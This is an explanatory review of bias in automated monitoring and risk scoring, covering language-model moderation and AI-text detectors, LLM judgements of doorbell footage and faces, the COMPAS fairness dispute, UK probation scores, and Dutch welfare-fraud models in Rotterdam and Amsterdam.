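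These studies used different questions and scoring from the hypothetical trials, so they can't show whether dialect bias has shrunk since 2024, but they do show that it still exists. It also extends beyond American dialects. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions of Large Language Models*, found bias in housing judgements when they added Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin to the comparison.

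A system that ranks messages for a human reviewer might be more biased than one that scores each message alone. Kondapally and colleagues found larger gaps when models compared two tweets side by side than when they rated tweets separately. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect was about 52% larger, although some versions of Llama did not show a consistent increase.

Attempts to reduce this bias have had mixed results. Kondapally and colleagues trained a Llama model to give both versions of a tweet the same score, but this reduced the average gap for only about half of the traits. Ullasci and colleagues had one model write an answer, a second criticise it for stereotypes and a third revise it. This reduced bias in all three models they tested, but they measured the bias with another language model, which may have missed some of it.

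### Non-native writers mistaken for AI

A monitor can also disadvantage a group without using a stereotype. Schools use AI-text detectors to look for cheating, and many detectors rely on perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of N words:

perplexity = exp[−(1/N) × Σ log P(each word | the words before it)]

If the model gives every word a probability of 1 in 20, the text's perplexity is 20. Language models tend to produce predictable text, so detectors treat low perplexity as a sign of AI writing. But people writing in a second language often use a smaller vocabulary and simpler grammar, which also makes their text more predictable.

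*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays people wrote for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly labelled 61% of these essays as AI-generated, compared with 5% of 88 essays by American 13- and 14-year-olds. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector and 18 by all seven.

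The two sets of essays differed in more than the writers' first language, so the researchers also had ChatGPT change the wording. The share of TOEFL essays flagged fell to 12% when ChatGPT made them sound more like the work of native speakers, and the share of American essays flagged rose to 57% when it simplified them. The detectors were therefore more likely to clear a student who had used AI to polish an essay than one who had written it alone.

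ChatGPT could also help cheaters avoid detection. The detectors caught all of the college application essays it wrote, but only 13% after it rewrote them in more literary language. Most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, so these error rates may not apply to newer products. A newer detector could still have the same bias if it treats plain, predictable writing as evidence of cheating.

### Home security videos

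Jain, Calacci and Wilson (2024) ran the most direct test of language models as camera monitors in *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"*. They gave three models frames from each of 928 videos that owners of Amazon's Ring doorbell cameras had shared online in 2019, and asked either whether a crime was happening or whether someone should call the police. Human viewers had identified thefts or break-ins in 39% of the videos.

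| | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.0 | Claude 3 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said a crime was happening | 0.5% | 0% | 12% |
| Recommended calling the police | 20% | 46% | 44% |
| Recommended it when viewers saw no crime | 12% | 39% | 43% |
| Recommended it for crimes in mostly white areas | 35% | 65% | 48% |
| Recommended it for crimes in other areas | 42% | 52% | 45% |

The GPT-4 figures exclude refusals, which were about 81% of its responses to the question about police. The wording of the request may also have affected the models' responses, because it described the footage as showing "an unfamiliar person near someone's home".

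Darker skin did not make any of the models significantly more likely to recommend calling the police. Gemini was slightly less likely to do so for darker-skinned people, though it also gave more ambiguous answers about them. Jain and colleagues suspect that skin tone had little effect because developers have given it so much attention.

The results for neighbourhoods were less clear. GPT-4 and Gemini were less likely to recommend calling the police in whiter areas, after the researchers adjusted for the type of activity, the time of day and other factors. The estimated chance that GPT-4 would recommend calling was about 16 percentage points lower in an area that was 80% white than in one that was 30% white. For Gemini, it was about 8 points lower. The request did not mention the location, so the models must have been responding to something in the images.

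This is weaker evidence of racial bias than it may seem. Without the adjustments, Gemini recommended calling the police more often for crimes in mostly white areas, and no model's rate differed significantly between areas when there was no crime. The GPT-4 estimate comes from only 257 videos, and GPT-4 refused more often in areas with fewer white residents. The adjustment also used just six broad types of activity, so GPT-4's more frequent mentions of delivery workers in white areas, for example, could reflect a stereotype or simply more deliveries.

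Claude had a different problem, which was that it recommended calling the police equally often for videos with and without a crime (45%) in areas that were not mostly white. In mostly white areas, it did so for 48% of videos with a crime and 42% of those without one.

### Judging suspicion from a face

More recent vision-language models often make judgements that no photograph could support. *FairLens* (Khazaie, Radwan and Raza, 2026) showed eight models 1,505 photographs of faces and asked whether each person looked suspicious, posed a security threat or resembled a criminal. The correct answer was "cannot tell" for eight of the nine multiple-choice questions about law and security. The ninth asked about an object that someone might mistake for a weapon, and the correct answer was "no".

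| Model | Correct answers on law and security |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 86.4% |
| Ovis2.5 | 84.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 82.8% |
| InternVL3 | 79.3% |
| CogVLM | 68.6% |
| Qwen3-VL | 45.7% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 26.2% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 7.0% |

Newer models were not always better, as Qwen3-VL did much worse than its predecessor. Calling someone a law-abiding civilian based on their face also counted as a mistake, so a wrong answer was not necessarily hostile.

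The rate of harmful answers to these questions differed between racial groups by an average of only 2.1 percentage points. That could still be a large relative difference if harmful answers were rare. Khazaie and colleagues did not test whether the gaps were statistically significant. They also used cropped photographs of faces, so their results may not apply to CCTV footage that shows clothing, movement and surroundings.

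### From experiments to real monitors

Most of these experiments tested models on questions that researchers had written, not on the requests and messages of a working surveillance system. The AI-text detectors were real products, though, and Sap and colleagues also tested Perspective, a public moderation tool from a Google sister company. It gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a toxicity score of 95% and "I saw him yesterday" 6%. Neither study tracked what happened to people after a school or platform flagged their writing.

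Even less is known about language models that monitor camera footage. Jain and colleagues report that Amazon was exploring language models for new Ring products, including a home security robot, but they did not test any of these products. *VESSI* (2026), which presents a vision-language system for surveillance and investigations, describes research on high-stakes, real-world use as limited. Testing the underlying model would not be enough to judge one of these systems, because the operator also chooses how to word the prompt, which images to send and which answers trigger an alert.

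## Can a risk score be fair to groups with different recorded rates?

A risk score is calibrated if a given score means the same level of risk in each group. When one group has a higher recorded rate of offending than another, a score generally can't be calibrated and also make mistakes at the same rate in both groups. Researchers proved this in 2016 and 2017, during a dispute over COMPAS, an American score for the risk of reoffending. The proofs don't establish which kind of fairness matters more. Judges and probation officers need to know whether a score is calibrated before they take it at face value, while comparing error rates shows which group suffers more from the score's mistakes.

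### The COMPAS dispute

Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, now called Equivant, bases its scores on the answers to 137 questions. Some answers come from defendants and the rest from criminal records. According to ProPublica, the American news organisation that started the dispute, the company does not disclose the exact calculation. Scores of 1 to 4 are low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. In Broward County, Florida, officials used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

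ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared the scores that defendants in Broward County, Florida, received in 2013 and 2014 with their later arrests. The journalists treated a medium or high score as a flag and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
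| Share of non-reoffenders with a flag (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Share of reoffenders with a flag (true positive rate) | 72% | 52% |
| Share of people with a flag who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica and Northpointe both described the data correctly, but they emphasised different measures. ProPublica focused on false positive rates. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had flagged Black defendants almost twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe replied that a flag meant much the same thing for both groups, since 63% of flagged Black defendants and 59% of flagged white defendants went on to reoffend.

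Some critics thought ProPublica should have counted only high scores as flags. With that stricter threshold, the false positive rates fall to 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white ones. The gap narrows from 21 percentage points to 11, but the ratio between the rates rises from about 2 to about 3, as often happens with stricter thresholds in face recognition.

Differences in criminal history explain only part of the gap. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of being flagged were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. Adjusting for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge reduced that ratio to 1.7.

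ProPublica also made a mistake that went unnoticed for three years, even though many researchers used its data. The records ended in early 2016, so they did not cover a full two years for people scored in late 2014. ProPublica dropped these people if they had not reoffended but kept them if they had. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found 998 reoffenders who should not have been in the two-year data. Without them, the base rates fall to 43% for Black defendants and 30% for white defendants.

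The correction does not affect ProPublica's main finding, because the false positive rate depends only on people who did not reoffend. It slightly weakens Northpointe's defence, because in the corrected data 55% of flagged Black defendants and 49% of flagged white defendants reoffended, a gap of six points instead of four. COMPAS also looks less useful overall, since 48% of all the people it flagged did not reoffend.

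### Why equal predictions bring unequal errors

Chouldechova showed that Northpointe's kind of fairness makes the disparity ProPublica found almost unavoidable. Let p be a group's base rate and PPV, or positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who have the outcome. In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the score correctly flags a share of them equal to the true positive rate. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the (1 − p)N people who don't reoffend gives:

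false positive rate = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × true positive rate

If two groups have the same positive predictive value (PPV) and true positive rate, their false positive rates depend only on the base rate, p, so the group with the higher base rate must have the higher false positive rate.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffenders | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders with a flag | 300 | 180 |
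| Non-reoffenders with a flag | 200 | 120 |
| PPV | 60% | 60% |
| True positive rate | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 200 of 500, or 40% | 120 of 700, or 17% |

Group A has more wrong flags because it has more flags of every kind. It also has fewer non-reoffenders, so the share of them who are wrongly flagged is even higher.

The same formula accounts for much of the gap in COMPAS's false positive rates. If COMPAS's PPV and true positive rate had been the same for Black defendants as for white ones, ProPublica's base rates would still have produced a false positive rate of 38% for Black defendants, compared with 23% for white ones. The actual rate for Black defendants was higher, at 45%, mainly because COMPAS flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders than of white ones.

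A court could equalise the false positive rates while keeping PPV equal, but Chouldechova calculated that COMPAS would then have to miss about 70% of Black reoffenders instead of 28%. The court could instead let PPV differ, for example by setting a different threshold for each group. Chouldechova thinks this may sometimes be the better choice, because allowing even a small difference in PPV makes a much wider range of error rates possible.

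This formula applies to a yes-or-no flag. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for the scores themselves, before anyone chooses a threshold. Its three conditions are that the score is calibrated within each group, that the average score among reoffenders is the same in both groups, and that the average score among non-reoffenders is too.

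A short calculation shows why these conditions conflict. In a calibrated group, the average score equals the base rate. If reoffenders have an average score of y and non-reoffenders an average score of x, then:

py + (1 − p)x = p, so x = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × (1 − y)

If reoffenders have an average score of 60% in both groups, non-reoffenders must average 40% in a group with a base rate of 50%, but only 17% in a group with a base rate of 30%.

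A score can meet all three conditions in only two cases. The first is perfect prediction, where every reoffender scores 100% and everyone else scores zero, so the base rates don't matter. The second is equal base rates, though the score might then meet the conditions only by giving everyone the same number. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The result holds for any method of estimating risk, including a judge's intuition, so replacing the software with people would not avoid the conflict.

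### What the records leave out

Both proofs assume that recorded outcomes are accurate. Suppose Groups A and B both reoffend at a rate of 50%, but police catch every reoffender in Group A and only 60% of those in Group B. The recorded base rates are then 50% and 30%, as in the table.

Suppose a score treats both groups equally by every measure, flagging 500 people in each group, of whom 300 in each group reoffend. If police catch all of Group A's reoffenders but only 60% of Group B's, whether or not they were flagged, the records will show only 180 reoffenders among Group B's 500 flagged people. The score's PPV for Group B will appear to be 36%, compared with 60% for Group A. A developer who "corrected" the score to match the records would lower Group B's scores and make a fair score unfair to Group A.

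Chouldechova acknowledges this problem, noting that American police solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015. As with other arrest data, the resulting bias in the COMPAS records could be in either direction.

The proofs show that anyone who judges COMPAS by the records has to choose between measures of fairness, but they can't show whether COMPAS was fair. Researchers still disagree about which measure to choose.

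### Calibration or error rates?

A score that isn't calibrated gives officials a reason to treat people differently by group. If the same score meant a higher risk for men than for women, a judge who wanted to be accurate would have to take sex into account. COMPAS had this problem in Broward County. ProPublica reported that 61% of men with high scores reoffended within two years, compared with 48% of women with high scores. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but the county did not use it.

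*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) argues that error rates are also a poor guide to how officials treat people, because they depend on how risk is spread within each group, not just on whether officials apply the same standard. For example, suppose police arrest another 500 people from Group A for trivial offences. All of them receive low scores and none reoffends. The false positive rate for Group A falls from 40% to 20%, even though the score still wrongly flags the same 200 people.

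The philosopher Brian Hedden makes a related argument in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021). Suppose each person holds a coin with a known chance of landing heads, and a forecaster predicts heads whenever that chance is above 50%. In one room, 50 people have coins with an 80% chance of heads and 50 have coins with a 20% chance. Another room has the same split, but the chances are 60% and 40%. About half the coins in each room will land heads, but the false positive rate will be 20% in the room with the more predictable coins and 40% in the other.

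The forecaster used all the relevant information and ignored which room people are in, so it is hard to see how the predictions could be unfair to anyone. Hedden concludes that fairness does not require equal error rates. Of the common statistical measures, he finds that only calibration within groups might be required.

One reply is that a defendant's risk score, unlike the chance printed on a coin, depends on which questions the developers asked and how well the answers predict behaviour in each group. A group may have many middling scores because its members really are hard to predict, or because nobody collected the information that would distinguish them. If better questions would have split the 60% and 40% coins into 90% and 10% coins, the people in that room suffer extra errors because of the developers' choice of questions.

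Calibration is also too easy to achieve. A probation office could score everyone by their neighbourhood's average risk and ignore their individual records. The scores would be calibrated, but the office would treat every low-risk resident of a high-crime area as dangerous. Corbett-Davies and Goel make the same point about lenders who judge applicants by neighbourhood and ignore their incomes, and accept that calibration does not rule out deliberate discrimination.

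The law professor Deborah Hellman defends a version of the error-rate approach in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020). She argues that equal predictive accuracy concerns what a judge should believe about a defendant, while fairness usually concerns what the judge does. She focuses on the ratio of false positives to false negatives (here, reoffenders who received low scores). Courts accept that some guilty people will go free because they consider it worse to punish the innocent. If a court struck that balance differently for Black and white defendants, there would be good reason to suspect that it valued the two groups' interests unequally.

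Barenstein's corrected figures imply that COMPAS wrongly flagged about 2.1 Black defendants for every one it wrongly rated low-risk. For white defendants, the ratio was about 1.1 to 1. Hellman treats such a difference as a reason to suspect unfairness, but not as proof.

Her measure also avoids part of the mathematical conflict, because a score can have equal PPVs and equal error ratios even when base rates differ. In the table of Groups A and B, the score wrongly flags 200 people in Group A and misses 200 reoffenders. In Group B, both numbers are 120. The error ratio is therefore one to one in each group, even though the false positive rates are 40% and 17%.

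Equal ratios can still be hard to achieve. To equalise them for COMPAS, a court might have to set a higher threshold for Black defendants. It would then detain some white defendants while releasing Black defendants with the same estimated risk, which supporters of a single threshold consider discrimination. But if the records overstate Black defendants' risk, a higher threshold could make the treatment of both groups better reflect their real risks. Hellman would rather reduce errors by making scores more accurate, and she argues that American law allows more use of race for that purpose than many developers assume.

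How much a false positive matters also depends on its consequences. If everyone flagged spent 12 months in jail and nobody else did, then at Broward County's false positive rates, Black non-reoffenders would spend an average of 2.6 months longer in jail than white ones. If a flag led to drug treatment or help with housing, the people the score missed might have more cause to complain. American federal probation officers use the PCRA score partly to direct this kind of help. Black offenders receive higher PCRA scores on average, but a study of about 34,000 people concluded that bias did not explain the difference.

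Calibration is a sensible minimum for any score that officials read as a probability, provided the recorded outcome is a fair measure of the real one. But whether a score justifies punishing or closely monitoring people also depends on how severe the harm is and how many people suffer it by mistake. The case for equalising error rates between groups is strongest where the records are suspect.

### Scores in British prisons and probation

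Court backlogs, overcrowded prisons and strained staff give British officials reasons to want more automated assessment. McClory Tiarks et al. (2026) mention these pressures in writing about the Probation Service, and find examples of AI at almost every stage of the criminal process.

Prisons and probation offices in England and Wales have used the Offender Assessment System, or OASys, since 2001. Staff record information about a person's housing, work, drug use, attitudes and other circumstances. Statistical formulas combine some of this information with criminal history to estimate the risk of reoffending. The scores inform decisions about bail, sentencing, prison category and access to rehabilitation. Staff completed 9,420 assessments in one week of January 2025, according to Statewatch's *UK*.

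An official evaluation published in 2015 found that the scores predicted reoffending better for white offenders than for Asian, Black and mixed-race offenders. It measured predictive validity, which is how well a score distinguishes people who reoffend from those who don't. A score with low validity for one group will tend to rate more of its members wrongly, both as high risk when they don't reoffend and as low risk when they do. But the finding doesn't show whether the scores for Black offenders were too high or too low.

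The evaluation also found that offenders overall reoffended less often than the scores predicted. Statewatch argues that inflated scores may lead to harsher decisions. Some prisoners told Statewatch that staff had entered the wrong offences or falsely linked them to gangs, and that it was hard to get the errors corrected. A formula that is calibrated on average can still give a badly wrong score to someone whose file contains errors.

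The government planned to introduce a replacement for OASys nationally in 2026. The 2015 results may not apply to the replacement, or to formulas the Ministry of Justice has revised since the evaluation.

### Predicting serious violence

The ministry has also studied whether it could better predict who will commit serious violence. In April 2025, the work became public under the name Homicide Prediction Project after Statewatch obtained documents about it. According to Desmarais (2025) in Euronews, the ministry said it wanted to "review offender characteristics that increase the risk of committing homicide".

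Statewatch objected that data from racist institutions would build discrimination into any prediction. It was also concerned about the use of information on mental health, addiction and disability, which officials expected to be useful for prediction. The Ministry of Justice had said in 2023 that the work was only research and would not affect anyone's path through the justice system. Statewatch pointed out that other project documents referred to "future operationalisation".

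In *Risk of Serious Violence of those already known to the Probation Service*, published in December 2025, Setchi, Madgwick and colleagues followed 274,811 people with at least one conviction. From 2015 to 2024, courts convicted 4.2% of them of homicide or another offence that caused serious non-sexual harm. The researchers had more than 1,500 variables from prisons, probation, a national police database and two local police forces.

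The local police data, which included dropped charges and incidents that never led to charges, did not significantly improve the ministry's predictions. This matters for fairness because such records depend heavily on whom officers choose to stop or suspect. But the local data covered fewer than 9% of the people in the study, so a larger sample might have changed the result. The researchers also thought police forces could use their own records to build separate predictors, with safeguards against bias.

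With a base rate of 4.2%, a tool that identified 60% of future violent offenders and wrongly flagged 10% of everyone else would be correct in only about 21% of its flags. Setchi and colleagues stress that statistics can show who has a higher risk but can't predict an individual offence with much certainty.

In their data, the base rate was 4.5% for men and 1.9% for women. By Chouldechova's formula, a score with the same PPV and true positive rate for both sexes would have a false positive rate about 2.4 times as high for men. Few people would call the score biased against men for that reason. Much of the objection in the case of race must therefore be about why the recorded rates differ, including how police treat Black people, and not only about the unequal error rates.

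In a wider review, *Machine learning for violence prediction*, Kozhevnikova, Yukhnenko and colleagues searched for studies published up to September 2025 and found 40 models. They judged the models' practical usefulness to be poor, partly because many were developed from small samples and might not work elsewhere.

### Police rankings of individuals

British police forces have tried their own scores. Durham's force used a model called HART from 2016 to 2021 to predict serious reoffending. More recently, West Midlands Police has been testing one score for the harm linked to a person's current offending and another for the chance of their moving on to more serious crimes. Setchi and colleagues report that neither score was in operational use when they wrote, and that an independent ethics committee publishes its papers and minutes on both.

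Each month, London's police use a points system called V100 to rank the 100 men they think pose the greatest risk to women. The programme had led to more than 200 convictions by autumn 2025, according to *Convicted by Prediction*, a blog post by rawveg that draws on a Telegraph report. The head of the College of Policing, which sets professional standards for officers, has proposed a national list of 1,000 men.

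With a ranking of this kind, the police choose how many men they can deal with, and the cut-off is the score of the last man on the list rather than a fixed level of risk. If officers record more information about men in one community, those men may get more points without being more dangerous. The convictions suggest that the list includes real offenders, but they are not enough to calculate a false positive rate or to check whether the same score means the same risk in every ethnic group.

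## Can a fair monitoring system be built on purpose?

Amsterdam tried to build a fair model for detecting welfare fraud, and it appeared to succeed in tests on past applications. When the city used the model on new applicants in 2023, the model was biased again, this time in the opposite direction, and officials ended the project. One failed pilot can't settle whether a fair system is possible, but this one was an unusually good test because the city measured bias before and after trying to remove it, compared the model with its own caseworkers, and gave the results to journalists. The city took this much care because earlier Dutch systems had gone badly wrong.

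### Nationality as a risk factor

The Dutch tax authority helps about 583,000 households pay for childcare. From 2013, it used a model to give each application a risk score from 0 to 1. The model compared the application with past correct and incorrect ones, using several dozen indicators such as the distance between the family's home and the nursery. Every month, staff checked the 100 highest-scoring applications by hand. They couldn't see why those applications had scored highly, and a check could delay a family's payments.

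One indicator was whether the applicant was a Dutch national. The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) investigated its use in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*. Tax officials told the authority that being foreign raised an applicant's score, though not enough by itself to make it high. Foreign parents need lawful residence to claim the benefit, but the model had no indicator for residence status and used only nationality. The authority called this unnecessary and discriminatory. Tax officials had dropped the indicator in October 2018 because it no longer helped to predict errors.

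The resulting scandal brought down the government in 2021. Over six years, officials had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The number of victims is now disputed. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) cites a newspaper investigation which found that the finance ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims in the later compensation scheme. In November 2026 a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of one affected parent, according to *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, a set of parliamentary questions by Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026).

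The model probably caused only part of the damage. At 100 applications a month, it would have picked out about 7,200 in six years, far fewer than the number of parents accused. Staff also used nationality without the model. In two fraud investigations, they requested the details of every applicant with a particular nationality. The regulator fined the finance minister a total of €2.75 million (*Besluit tot boeteoplegging*, 2021).

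### Rotterdam's 315 inputs

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model that the consulting firm Accenture helped build to rank about 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of breaking the rules. Investigators looked into roughly the top 1,000 each year. The model included many proxies for race, ethnicity and place of birth, though it did not include those variables themselves.

Reporters obtained the model through public records requests. The city refused to release the training data but accidentally left it in the code of a file of charts. Lighthouse Reports' *A detailed explainer on what we did and how we did it* describes how the reporters tested the model. To isolate the effect of sex, for example, they made two copies of the records, listed everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other, and compared the scores. They also used the unaltered records to compare groups, such as parents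 and non-parents, that differed in other ways too.

| Comparison | How many times as likely to get a high-risk score | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Poor Dutch instead of good Dutch | 2.2 | Same people, language inputs changed |
| Woman instead of man | 1.25 | Same people, sex changed |
| Migrant mother instead of single Dutch man | More than 5 | Same people, several inputs changed |
| People with money problems and people without | More than 2 | Groups as they were |

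About 20 of the model's inputs concerned language, and 54 came from caseworkers' own judgements, including remarks on appearance. The model recorded only whether a caseworker had written a comment, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023). A note that someone "shows desire to achieve results" therefore had the same effect as a note that they showed no such desire.

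The training data was also unrepresentative. It covered 12,707 people whom the city had already investigated, about half of whom had broken a rule, compared with 21% in a random sample of recipients. Only 52 were under 27, whereas a representative sample would have included about 880. Yet age was the most important input, and being young raised the score.

The city had chosen some people for investigation at random, some after anonymous tips and some in sweeps of particular groups. If tips uncover violations more often than random checks do and mostly concern women, a model trained on the results will rate women as riskier even when both sexes break the rules equally often. The training label also combined deliberate fraud with honest mistakes on forms, which people with poor Dutch may make more often.

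These tests show whom the model rated as risky but not whether it was wrong about them, because Rotterdam would not release the outcomes of its investigations. Young people or parents might have broken the rules more often. However, the model was a weak predictor for everyone. The city's evaluation found it 50% more accurate than random selection, which suggests investigators would find a violation in about 32 of every 100 people the model selected, instead of 21 of every 100 selected at random.

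Rotterdam accepted that the model was biased and said its own tests had shown this too. It had changed the inputs four times before suspending the model in 2021, after a critical outside review.

### What Amsterdam did differently

Amsterdam began designing its model, Smart Check, in 2019. Caseworkers there screen every welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records and visit people's homes. Investigators find nothing wrong in more than half of these cases. The city wanted Smart Check to take over the screening and send investigators fewer applications, a larger share of which contained errors. It hoped to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

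The model had only 15 inputs, including previous benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. Developers left out sex, nationality, age and postcode. They chose an "explainable boosting machine", which adds up a separate contribution from each input, so staff can see what raised a score. The model sent any application that scored above 0.56 for further investigation.

The city's data protection officer, a municipal privacy commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the plan, but the Participation Council, a committee of 15 welfare recipients and advocates, opposed it. Its members persuaded the city to use fewer inputs and leave out age, but in March 2022 they called for an end to the experiment, arguing that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Their opposition may be typical. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically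 disadvantaged?* describes research showing that benefit recipients largely reject AI in welfare decisions, and that even a right of appeal raises their trust only slightly.

Smart Check also had a weakness that better inputs couldn't fix. Its developers trained it on 3,400 past investigations, labeled by whether each application had been "investigation-worthy", a judgment the city admitted was partly subjective. More than half of the training cases were labeled investigation-worthy, although caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

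### The first test and the correction

In May 2022 the city ran Smart Check on about a year of earlier applications. Investigators then re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results for the original model by nationality:

| | Dutch | Not Dutch |
|---|---|---|
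| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city chose to equalise the second row, the share of all people in a group whom the model wrongly flags. Officials wanted each group to bear the same burden of needless investigations. By that measure, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag a foreign applicant than a Dutch one. It was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag someone with a non-Western nationality as someone with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag a man than a woman.

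Equalising that row would still have left a gap in the third row. If 13.7% of each group had been wrongly flagged, the chance of a flag for applicants with nothing to investigate would have been 34% for foreign applicants and 26% for Dutch applicants.

The city also measured bias among its caseworkers, which governments rarely do before introducing a model. The caseworkers were biased in the opposite direction from Smart Check, wrongly flagging Dutch applicants and women more often. Overall, the first version of Smart Check was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were.

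To correct the model, the developers reweighted the training data. Suppose the data contains 100 Western applicants, of whom 40 deserved investigation, and 100 non-Western applicants, of whom 60 did. The developers can count each of the 40 as 1.25 people and each of the 60 as 0.83 people, so both groups contribute 50. They swap the two weights for applicants who did not deserve investigation. The weighted data then shows no link between nationality and the label, so an input that is only a clue to nationality no longer helps the model predict the label. As with arrest records, reweighting can erase a real difference between groups.

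The correction worked on the old applications, where the model now wrongly flagged nearly equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. Internal tests also found it 20% more accurate than caseworkers. In *Researchworthiness*, an entry in its public algorithm register, the Municipality of Amsterdam stated that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

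### The live pilot

In mid-2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the corrected model. An enforcement officer checked each flagged application before anyone opened a full investigation, and a different employee made the final decision on benefits.

| | Nationality wrongly flagged more often | Sex wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| Original model, old applications | Not Dutch | Men |
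| Reweighted model, old applications | Nearly equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | Dutch | Women |

The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag a woman than a man. It also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating.

The city's head of social affairs, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot in November 2023 and later said he would have found such a biased algorithm very hard to justify. Project manager Paul de Koning wanted about 12 more months of testing, but conceded that the city could not be sure the model was not discriminating. The project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

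Some of the apparent reversal could be chance. If the pilot had included 800 men and 800 women, and the model had wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a 22% difference would mean it wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women. A gap that size could easily arise in a sample of 1,600 even if the model treated the sexes equally. Lighthouse Reports also had to rely on totals calculated by the city, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results. But the pilot also failed to reduce investigations, which was a problem regardless of the size of the bias.

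### Why the correction did not last

The excess of flags is the easier failure to explain. A model trained on data in which half the cases deserve investigation will expect to find about as many among new applicants. If only 7% of new applicants really deserve it, a score of 56% is far too high:

real odds = (0.56 ÷ 0.44) × (0.07 ÷ 0.93) = 0.096, or a chance of about 9%

This assumes that only the base rate differs between the two sets of applicants and that the caseworkers' 7% was about right. If so, the model would flag people with about a one in eleven chance of deserving investigation. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the city could have fixed this by raising the threshold, but that the reversed bias is harder to explain.

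Reweighting balances errors only for the applicants in the data. Suppose a model flags everyone with more than three past addresses, and 10% of honest applicants in each group, Dutch and foreign, have that many. The next year, rising rents force more Dutch applicants to move, and the share of honest Dutch applicants with more than three past addresses rises to 15%. The model now wrongly flags honest Dutch applicants 1.5 times as often as honest foreign ones, although nobody has changed it. Nobody has shown that this happened in Amsterdam, but a balance achieved on applications from 2021 and early 2022 could have shifted similarly by the summer of 2023.

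Investigators may also have used a different standard for a correct flag in the pilot, because the label is so subjective and their judgements now had consequences. In the first test, they knew that their judgements would not affect anyone.

Correcting for nationality also moved errors onto another group. The original model already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and reweighting widened that gap. A model that relies less on inputs linked to nationality has to rely more on other inputs, some of which may be linked to having children. The city didn't notice because it hadn't checked the results for parents.

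Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned of a related problem before the pilot. A model can be fair to migrants overall and to women overall but unfair to migrant women. Suppose there are four groups of equal size and a model wrongly flags these shares of each:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Migrants | 15% | 5% |
| Non-migrants | 5% | 15% |

The model wrongly flags migrant women three times as often as migrant men. A test of gender or migrant status alone would miss this, because the average rate of wrongful flags is 10% for women, men, migrants and non-migrants. Developers can test combinations of characteristics, but each characteristic they add makes the groups smaller, and a pilot of 1,600 applications soon has too few in each group for a reliable comparison.

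### Was it still worth trying?

When Amsterdam stopped the pilot, the work went back to caseworkers, whom the city had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, regards that return as a decision that also has biased results. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asks why people hold software to a higher standard than officials, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically. Amsterdam has promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but has postponed it several times.

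Testing also kept the harm small. Because the city measured errors by group, it found the problem within months and stopped, while Rotterdam ranked people for about four years. France's social security agency told Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its own model for bias, so any bias in the model could continue undetected.

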